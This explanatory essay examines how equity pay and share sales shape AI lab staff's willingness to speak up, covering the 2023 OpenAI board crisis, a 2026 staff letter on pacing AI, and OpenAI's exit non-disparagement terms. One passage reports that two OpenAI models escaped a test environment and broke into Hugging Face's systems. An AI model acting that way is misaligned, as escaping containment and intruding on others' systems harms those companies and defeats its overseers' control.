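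*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies did more to manage their reported earnings when ordinary employees' option pay rose. They did this through business decisions rather than bookkeeping. Postponing research spending to improve a quarter's profit is an example of such a decision. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense, and neither an overvalued share price nor a shortage of cash explained it. The result makes it more believable that equity affects ordinary staff, although the study did not cover whistleblowing.

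Money can also encourage people to speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that monetary incentives help explain why employees report fraud.

These studies carry over only partly to AI safety. False accounts directly inflate a share price, so options lose value when the truth comes out. But a worrying test result may have little effect on the price, or investors may even take it as a sign that the model is powerful. The comparison is closest when a disclosure would delay an important product or threaten a planned sale of shares.

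### Staff as management's allies

Companies have long used staff ownership as a defence against takeovers. Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, used a mathematical model to explain why workers might side with managers against an outside bidder. In the model, managers own few shares and like an easy life, so they pay well and don't supervise closely. Other shareholders bear most of the cost. Workers know that a bidder who bought a controlling stake would gain more from cutting wages than the managers would. If the workers own enough shares, they can act as "white squires", friendly shareholders who refuse to sell to the bidder.

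Staff shareholdings give the defenders a large advantage in a takeover. Suppose, in a one-year model, that a takeover would cut wages by $10 million and that staff own 10% of the shares. Other shareholders will sell at a price that values the company at $10 million more than it is worth under its current managers. Staff need a price that values it at $100 million more, because their 10% of the increase has to replace all their lost wages. The bidder would therefore pay staff $9 million more than their shares would be worth after the takeover. Its only profit would be on the shares it already held, which would be $0.5 million if it held 5%. The takeover would lose money unless the bidder could get control without the staff's shares.

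Companies have used this defence. Polaroid gave staff a large block of shares when the investment company Shamrock Holdings tried to take it over. Under a Delaware law of 1987, a bidder generally had to win 85% of the shares or wait three years to complete a takeover, so friendly shareholders with 15% could be enough to delay a takeover. Pagano and Volpin cite an estimate by the economist Joshua Rauh that each extra percentage point of staff ownership reduces the likelihood of a takeover by up to 2 points.

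*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2018) tested the theory on 3,778 acquisitions by American companies between 1996 and 2009. When staff owned at least 5% of the buyer, its shares did worse on the announcement. When staff held such a stake, managers who bought other companies mainly to build an empire were also less likely to face a takeover bid in the next three years.

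To check whether some other feature of these companies explained both the staff ownership and the bad acquisitions, the researchers compared similar companies, used differences in state takeover law, and looked at staff ownership that could be predicted from taxes and local job markets. They still found the link between staff ownership and bad acquisitions. It was concentrated in companies that treated their employees well, which suggests that staff protected managers in return for good treatment rather than out of habit.

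In Pagano and Volpin's model, workers defend their wages, and their shares mainly give them the power to do it, whereas staff at an AI company often most want to protect the shares themselves. The opponent may also be a nonprofit board that wants to slow the company down, rather than a bidder who wants more profit from it. Staff, managers and outside investors could then all have a financial interest in opposing the board, which would be a broader alliance than the one in the model.

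Sam Altman fits one part of the theory fairly well, because he has no equity in the company he runs and it pays its staff extremely well. But competition for researchers explains the high pay without any alliance, and Anthropic's staff are also rich even though its founders own a lot of stock.

### Whether cash makes staff independent

A common argument for regular share sales is that employees with money in the bank are freer to disagree with the company. An employee who has already sold $10 million in shares can resign without worrying about her mortgage, and she can pay a lawyer if the company threatens her.

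Losing $4.8 million matters less to someone with other savings, which the formula in dollars doesn't account for. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, an employee whose only wealth is $8 million of shares would feel a fall to $3.2 million about three times as strongly as a colleague with the same shares and $10 million in cash.

The argument also applies to former staff. According to 李 in *IPO前再套现*, OpenAI let both current and former employees sell equity in its August 2026 tender offer. A former employee who sold all her equity would no longer lose money if her criticism hurt the company.

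Selling shares gives employees less independence if they stay at the lab. New awards replace some of the shares they have sold, and a rising price can leave them with more at stake than before. An employee who sells $2 million of a $10 million holding, and then sees the price double, has $16 million at stake. Any independence a sale brings also begins only when the employee receives the money.

Employees who have cashed out may use their financial independence to leave quietly, which removes a critic from the company. Nobody seems to have studied and published whether AI employees speak up or resign more often after a share sale. A sale could plausibly affect these choices, but the argument rests on general reasoning about wealth.

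### Holders who cannot sell soon

Shares can also make people cautious. Suppose that skipping a safety test would raise the share price by 5% now but create a 10% chance of an accident within two years, and that an accident would cut the price by 80%. An employee who sells $8 million of shares next month would gain $400,000 from skipping the test. A colleague who must hold the same shares for two years would lose about $270,000 on average.

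*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a study by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), which found that people with unrestricted stock were less willing to report wrongdoing than people who could not sell theirs freely. A lock-up might therefore make staff more careful about risks that build slowly, though it also makes them more anxious about the price on the day it ends.

Holding shares makes an employee cautious only about harms that would lower the share price before she sells. A long holding period also doesn't help much in a dispute over a pending sale, because the dispute itself is the immediate threat to her wealth.

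### Staff who act against their stake

AI employees have often taken positions that could cost their companies money. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter against confidentiality agreements that prevented them from raising safety concerns. Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. Former OpenAI employees later opposed the company's restructuring in an open letter and asked a court to hear their objections, according to Fortune.

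Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their AI for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, so the staff were opposing a possible source of revenue.

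These cases show that equity doesn't determine what staff say, but they are less informative about how strongly it influences them, because one signature barely changes the signer's expected payout either way. If an employee would lose $100,000 if her company gave up a contract, and her signature makes that 0.1 percentage points more likely, signing costs her an expected $100. The risk of annoying her manager probably matters more to her. Someone who resigns before a large award vests gives up the money for certain, which is much better evidence that other things mattered more to her.

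### The July 2026 letter on the pace of AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its other co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

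Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a way to slow the industry down when they had large payouts ahead of them. OpenAI was about to complete its $7 billion sale of staff shares, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. If money controlled what they said, staying silent would have been safer.

But the letter put little of that money at risk. The signers did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Building any international system would take much longer than closing OpenAI's staff sale.

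Even the direction of the financial effect is unclear. A slowdown could postpone revenue and lower the value of every AI company, but it could also help the leading companies by holding back rivals and reducing what the leaders have to spend on computing power. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) mentions, among the criticisms of the letter, the risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. An employee at a leading company could sign to benefit the public, to protect the value of her shares, or for both reasons.

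If the whole letter raised the chance of a slowdown by 0.1 percentage points, and a slowdown would cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, each shareholder would expect to lose 0.02% of their holding. An employee with $10 million of shares would expect to lose $2,000. A co-founder, whose shares were worth $20 billion at the listing price, would expect to lose $4 million, though the founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

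Signers took little risk with their careers either, because they were signing a letter that their employers supported rather than one against their board. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

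The signers also had an obvious reason for concern unrelated to shares. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan describes widespread alarm inside the labs afterwards.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the letter's careful wording, which separated preparing for a slowdown from demanding one and so attracted people who would not have signed a stronger text. That helped the letter, but it makes the signatures less useful as evidence of willingness to give up money, because people who would accept a large financial loss to slow AI down could sign alongside people who would accept none.

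Some of the personal comments published with the letter went further. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described a "deadly race" and said people must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Staff in a boardroom dispute face the same problem, since each person is more willing to act once she knows that others agree. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. A staff letter asking OpenAI or Anthropic to delay its next model while the labs worked on this would put the signers' own shares at much greater risk than this letter did.

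## The staff letter at OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had dismissed three days earlier. Many of them had expected to sell some of their equity within weeks, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The board agreed to reinstate him the day after the letter appeared. This is probably the best-documented case of staff with a pending payout taking sides in a governance dispute, partly because several participants later testified under oath in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's turn towards profit.

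### How the board came to dismiss Altman

Three of the nonprofit board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three had no equity in OpenAI, but Sutskever, who joined them in dismissing Altman, did. The usual description of the board as having no financial interest in the company is therefore not quite right for the four who dismissed him.

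Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

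Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reproduces a 2024 interview in which Toner gave her version. She said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said that he had described himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. By her account, two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust him either. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley described much the same concerns when she testified at the 2026 trial.

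The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers about their plan, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. As a result, they had no prepared allies among the staff, at Microsoft or among the investors about to buy employees' equity. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

### From the dismissal to the return

The board dismissed Altman on a video call at noon on Friday 17 November, San Francisco time. By Brockman's account, the board told him about twenty minutes later that he was losing his board seat but could stay on as president. The public statement, as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, said Altman was dismissed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive.

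Many employees learned of the change from an internal message and the company's public blog, Kaur reported for Reuters. Brockman quit that afternoon. Three more people, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, left the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend Murati tried to rehire Altman and Brockman, although the board had chosen her to replace Altman. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI team.

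The staff letter became public on Monday 20 November. The signers wrote that they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgement and care" for OpenAI's mission and employees. They demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. They threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all the signers, if these demands were not met.

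The number of signatures rose quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 of about 700 staff. A Bloomberg Law article, republished by Rutgers University, put the share at almost 95% by Monday afternoon. A widely reported later count was 738 of about 770, or 96%. Sutskever signed less than three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board that also included the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November, according to Fortune (2023), but did not yet rejoin the board.

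### The share sale during the crisis

Before the dismissal, investors led by Thrive Capital were in the final stages of buying equity from OpenAI's staff through a tender offer. The sale could have closed in December, but nobody had been paid. On 18 November, the day after the dismissal, The Information reported that the sale was in doubt, so the threat to employees' payout was public two days before the letter appeared.

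The sale was in doubt for only a few days. After Altman's return, The Information reported that it was back on track at the same $86 billion valuation. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of equity, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. One of them, Ashton Kutcher's Sound Ventures, had committed about $100 million before the dismissal, but it was unclear whether it would still take part.

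By 1 December, OpenAI had given employees an extra month to decide, until 5 January 2024, according to HR Katha's *No change in OpenAI’s tender offer plan for employees* (2023). The crisis therefore delayed the sale slightly but didn't change the price.

Some outsiders who discussed the letter in *Why did OpenAI employees sign* thought the board had made an obvious blunder by not waiting until employees had their money. Others replied that the board could not risk a delay, since Altman was trying to remove Toner and might have replaced the majority that opposed him. Toner's account supports the second view. Even if the board had waited, employees would still have had money at stake, because $1 billion was, by some estimates, a small fraction of what they owned.

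### Estimates of individual holdings

The most quoted estimate comes from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. According to Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force*, an engineer with two years at OpenAI would have had about $8 million of PPUs to sell at the $86 billion valuation. Asplund puts technical staff's pay at at least $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash, which leaves roughly $620,000 a year in PPUs, or $1.24 million over two years.

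Units worth $1.24 million would have to grow about 6.5 times in value to reach $8 million, which implies that OpenAI granted them at a valuation of around $13 billion. But Asplund also writes that investors who bought in 2021 had a paper return of 4.3 times, which implies a 2021 valuation of $20 billion. The $8 million figure therefore depends heavily on the starting valuation.

| Valuation at which the engineer received the units | Value at $86 billion |
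|---|---|
| All at about $13 billion | $8 million |
| All at $20 billion | $5.3 million |
| Half at $20 billion and half at $28 billion | $4.6 million |

The last row uses the valuation from OpenAI's spring 2023 funding round for the second year's units. All three figures ignore tax and dilution and assume that engineers hired in 2021 were already on 2023 pay. Senior staff probably had much more, and support staff much less.

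Employees also could not all have sold $8 million of units. If 770 employees had shared the whole $1 billion equally, each would have received $1.3 million. An engineer with $8 million of units might have sold a sixth of them, and the value of the rest would still have depended on OpenAI surviving the dispute.

### Money

Axios' *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* reported that nearly all employees had been looking forward to selling some of their shares. If the coming payout was the main reason for the letter, employees who could sell should have been keener to sign than those who could not. Headcount figures allow a rough check. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 in November had joined that year. If the reported two-year restriction on selling PPUs applied to them, they could not have sold any to Thrive's group.

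Only about 32 employees did not sign. Even if all 32 were among those 395 newcomers, 92% of the newcomers signed, so the prospect of cash that winter can't have been necessary for most of them to sign. They still owned units that would lose value if the company collapsed, and they could hope to sell them in a later year. This weakens the claim that staff signed to save this particular sale, but it has little bearing on the claim that they signed to protect their equity in general.

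Toner thinks money mattered to some of the employees. She said that people fell in line because they were "about to make a lot of money from this upcoming tender offer", or because they loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about their work. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, said more bluntly in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that employees wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". She describes their financial interest accurately, but she infers their motive from it.

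Sutskever is the only signer whose financial interest came up in detail under oath. When asked whether he had worried on the Saturday after the dismissal about losing his equity, he said "I was not concerned". His lawyer told him not to say what it was worth. At the trial, when the company was worth about $850 billion, he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. At a company valuation of $86 billion, the same fraction would have been worth roughly $700 million.

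Sutskever had good reason to deny a financial motive, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But the size of his stake can't by itself explain why he changed sides, because he held the same stake when he voted against Altman on Friday and when he signed the letter on Monday. His view of what would happen to the company seems to have changed, which could have made him fear for his equity, for OpenAI's work, or for both.

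Investors had a more straightforward financial interest. Asplund calculated that Khosla Ventures' $50 million investment was worth $4.3 billion on paper at the sale price. Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. If that is right, people with a great deal of money at stake helped organise the protest, but this would not explain why employees agreed to sign.

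### Loyalty to Altman

Employees who were mainly loyal to Altman would probably have been willing to follow him even against their own interests. Brockman and the three people who left on the first day fit this description best. They put their equity at risk by resigning before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before anyone knew that hundreds of colleagues would support them.

Staff have also rebelled on behalf of a boss when no share sale was expected. The Bloomberg Law article describes how employees of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, protested for weeks in 2014 after the company removed its president, Arthur T. Demoulas. He got his job back. The case makes it easier to believe that OpenAI's staff could have acted out of loyalty to their leader.

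But some signers clearly did not trust Altman. Sutskever signed a few weeks after writing that Altman lied to his executives and set them against one another. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and still wanted Altman back. She later testified that problems with him continued after his return (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Taylor responded to Toner's interview by noting that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. That figure shows how widely staff wanted Altman back, but it can't measure their confidence in his honesty, because two of his best-informed critics also supported his return.

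During the crisis many employees, including Murati, posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The posts suggest a loyalty to colleagues that might have been as strong as any loyalty to Altman. An engineer whose whole team was about to move to Microsoft had a reason to sign the letter even if she had never met Altman.

### The board's poor explanation

On this account, employees objected to how the board acted and might have accepted the same decision with better reasons. The people who knew most about the board's evidence should then have been the most willing to support the board. Murati does not fit this easily, because she knew much of the evidence and still objected. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the dismissal.

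Nadella testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to disclose, and he called the board's conduct "amateur city". Sutskever thought the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced, and that they had received poor legal advice. He admitted that he had not checked Murati's stories with most of the people named in them. To defend the decision to staff in detail, a director would have had to rely partly on second-hand claims.

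The findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, support part of this account. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman without realising this would "destabilize" the company and without first letting him respond to its concerns, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024). OpenAI said the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the dismissal did not stem from worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

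OpenAI published only a summary of the review. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw it, and both had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that she was troubled that the public never learned what the investigators had found. The published findings concern the behaviour of Altman and the board, so they can't establish why employees signed the letter.

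The directors' silence also let others explain the dismissal to staff. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board that distrusted Altman but could not persuade executives and employees to replace him. Better communication would probably have won over some people, but it may not have been enough, because it would not have protected employees' equity or stopped Microsoft from hiring Altman.

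### Fear that the company would collapse

Fear of collapse would explain why even Altman's critics wanted him back, and it is the reason participants have given most often. At the trial, Sutskever said of OpenAI, "I didn't want it to be destroyed." Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called his change of sides a "Hail Mary". Murati testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

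Toner agrees that staff feared this, but she thinks they had a misleading picture of their choices. In her account, people inside the company heard early on that either Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing or OpenAI would be destroyed. Many employees then made this prediction more accurate by threatening to leave, though the eventual settlement matched neither outcome.

The process resembled a bank run, in that each person who prepared to leave made OpenAI less valuable to those who stayed and gave them a stronger reason to leave too. One participant in *Why did OpenAI employees sign* made this argument about the value of PPUs, but it also applies to someone who cared only about the research. If the best colleagues and the computing power were going to Microsoft, a safety researcher might have thought she could do more good there than in a nearly empty company.

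Fear of collapse therefore overlaps with the financial explanation. An employee who said she wanted to save the company might have been thinking of her units, her friends or humanity, and a collapse would have harmed her in any of these cases. Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment found a self-serving bias, which suggests that she might not have known herself how much each motive influenced her.

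### Peer pressure and fear of retaliation

If employees signed partly because others had, the last few hundred signatures would be weaker evidence of their signers' views than the first few dozen. The count rose from just over 500 to around 95% of staff on the same Monday, which is consistent with that, but also with the simpler possibility that the organisers circulated the letter overnight, when many people were asleep.

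Toner said that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, and that those with bad experiences of him could not object once others began calling for his return. This is plausible, since the signatures were public inside the company and a missing name could have been conspicuous if he came back. But Toner was also explaining her own defeat, so she had a reason to favor an account in which staff secretly agreed with her. Only statements from the employees themselves, or a secret vote, could show how many did.

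Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried afterwards because the new directors lacked the previous directors' experience in safety. She stayed at the company for about another year. One person's testimony doesn't show how common such doubts were among the hundreds of signers.

### Visas and Microsoft's offer

Many foreign engineers in the United States work on H-1B visas. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Visa holders at OpenAI therefore had a special reason to fear its collapse, and they would have been slow to threaten resignation unless another employer had promised them work. Once Microsoft promised them jobs, they would probably have signed about as readily as anyone else. Nobody seems to have published how many signers held such visas or how they behaved,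 so this is only a reasonable guess.

Microsoft's promise of jobs made the employees' threat to leave believable. Hetzner (2023) argues in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that the resulting risk of an exodus ended the crisis. Microsoft had its own reasons for the promise. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he had feared a mass departure and had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

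Microsoft's promise to match pay is a weaker explanation for the signatures because it became public late. On Tuesday 21 November, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly told OpenAI's staff that the company had seen their petition and would match their compensation. By then about 95% of them had signed. The public promise can't have persuaded people who signed on Monday, though some may have heard of it privately before Tuesday. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had also publicly offered to match their pay.

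Matching employees' pay would also not have replaced the equity they already held. An engineer on $925,000 a year could have earned the same at Microsoft and still lost most of the $5–8 million of units she had built up at OpenAI. She would have done best financially if the threat to leave succeeded without anyone having to leave. An employee who cared mainly about working with Altman would have been nearly as happy at Microsoft.

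### What the signatures leave open

Because almost everyone signed, the signatures are poor evidence for choosing between these explanations. A researcher would normally compare groups, such as employees with large and small holdings, or visa holders and citizens, but only about 32 people did not sign, so there is hardly any difference to find. The order in which people signed would be more useful, especially combined with their vested units and the date each could first sell. OpenAI might be able to reconstruct some of this information but has not published it.

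The number of signatures also can't show how many employees would have resigned. Signing did not legally bind anyone to leave, and the board gave way before employees had to choose. Some might have gone to Microsoft, others to Google or Anthropic, and others might have stayed to see what Shear did. The board had to guess how many would leave while the letter was still gathering signatures.

The signers did not necessarily reject OpenAI's mission. They accused the board of failing to care for it, and an employee could sincerely think that a working OpenAI under Altman would serve humanity better than a ruined one.

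### Why the board gave way

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports that WilmerHale found the board had acted within its discretion, but also that his conduct "did not mandate removal". No shareholder could vote the directors out, and the outside directors had no equity to lose. For a few days, the structure worked as intended, as the directors removed the chief executive just before a large share sale, regardless of the effect on the share price.

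The directors had authority over OpenAI's offices and contracts, but they could not order employees to keep working there. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said publicly during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", a remark that Zilis recalled at the trial as terrifying. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, it could have carried on much of the work without the nonprofit's supervision.

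This weakened the board's only remaining threat. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it could be consistent. She had a case in principle, since a charity that exists to make AI safe for humanity might have to close a dangerous company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right, but he did not think these were such circumstances. Because Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, closing OpenAI would probably not have stopped the research, and the public would have lost the board's oversight of it.

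The board also looked for another way to keep the company running. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday it discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger with a rival would have done little to reassure staff who were waiting to sell OpenAI units at an agreed price.

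By Monday, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman was publicly demanding that the board resign. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her in a way she regarded as intimidation. The directors had no large shareholder to support them, and no equity or money of their own to compensate employees for a failed sale. Independence from investors had made it easier for them to act against Altman, but it also meant that nobody with money or computing power had a strong reason to take their side.

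The directors could still bargain, because Altman could not legally return as chief executive of OpenAI without the board's agreement. They used this to keep D'Angelo on the board, keep Altman and Brockman off it, and obtain an investigation. Microsoft had meanwhile discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two of them, though Nadella described its views as suggestions. After WilmerHale finished its review, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat in March 2024, less than four months after the agreement that had kept him off the board.

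## Threats to vested equity when staff leave or speak

Former employees no longer have a job at OpenAI to lose, but the company can still affect what they get for any equity they hold. Until May 2024, OpenAI used this power to get departing staff to promise lifelong silence. The threat to their equity already existed during the November 2023 crisis, so former employees who knew Altman well and still held equity had a financial reason to keep quiet about him. Nobody has shown that they would otherwise have spoken up for the board.

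### How earned equity can depend on silence

Employees tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already received. A contract generally requires each side to give something, so a company can't demand a new promise from a departing employee just by letting her keep equity she already owns. The company can avoid this problem by attaching a condition when it first grants the equity. The employee accepts her first units on terms that let the company cancel them, even after vesting, unless she signs a "general release" when she leaves.

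A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, and most new recruits would readily agree to sign one when they leave. But they agree before seeing the text, which the company supplies when they resign. The company can add a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and a ban on revealing that the agreement exists. A short deadline then leaves the departing employee little time to find a lawyer.

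The company can also threaten an employee's equity without cancelling it. It may have the right to buy her units back at a price it calculates, or to exclude her from the next tender offer. While the company is private, exclusion from sales is almost as bad as cancellation, because she could not turn her units into cash.

Suppose someone holds $4 million of vested units and thinks that giving a critical interview would create a 10% chance of permanent exclusion. The interview then has an expected cost of up to $400,000. The company can deter her without mentioning interviews, as long as she knows it has the power to exclude her and can't predict when it would use it.

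### What the OpenAI documents contained

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement public on 17 May 2024. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later, Vox published some of the underlying documents.

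The main condition, set out in the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed staff equity, was that former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A separation letter repeated this in plain language. The non-disparagement agreement offered them nothing in return except equity that had already vested.

A separate clause allowed OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. This also threatened current staff, because an employee who expected to be fired after an argument with management had to worry about losing equity she had earned years earlier.

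OpenAI also gave people much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and got a reminder of the seven-day limit. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". California requires employers to allow at least five business days for consulting a lawyer about a separation agreement, so the deadline may have been lawful. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

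After one former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The incorporation documents gave the company full discretion over who could sell. If OpenAI had carried out this second threat, it could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

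CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported another clause, which let OpenAI buy out a former employee at any time for the "Fair Market Value" of the units. Staff had told the US tax authorities that this value was $0 when they received each grant, and some asked whether the company could now take the units for nothing. That fear was probably too pessimistic, because a claim on future profit can be worth nothing for tax purposes when granted and still become very valuable later. But the clause let OpenAI choose the date of the buyout, which could matter almost as much. A buyout at the spring 2023 valuation of $27 billion would have paid less than a third of what the same units were worth that winter, when the valuation was $86 billion.

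### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI that is generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement and confirmed publicly that refusing meant he had to give up his equity.

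Kokotajlo said the equity had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) valued it at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had about $350,000 without it. If each doubling of wealth matters equally, he would have felt the loss about ten times as strongly as a colleague with the same equity and another $10 million in the bank.

He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, although he wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. His refusal preserved his right to give opinions about the company, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

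Kokotajlo thought he was giving up most of his family's wealth, so his case is strong evidence that something mattered more to him than the money. We can infer little from it about his colleagues, most of whom signed when they left. OpenAI later said it had not cancelled anyone's units, so he appears to have kept his.

Several others also said they had never signed the agreement, in replies to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list of former staff who might be under such terms. Another reply came from someone who was never under a non-disparagement agreement and had left before any equity vested, so OpenAI had no units to threaten.

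### OpenAI's explanation and the release

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised, saying it should never have been there and that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

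Vox then found Altman's signature on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, and Kwon's on the separation letter. Altman's signature shows that he approved the terms, but he could have signed long legal documents without reading every clause. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about what he knew. Markov knew what Altman had told the staff, but this doesn't establish what Altman had read. Markov was also working for Anthropic, a competitor, when he made the declaration.

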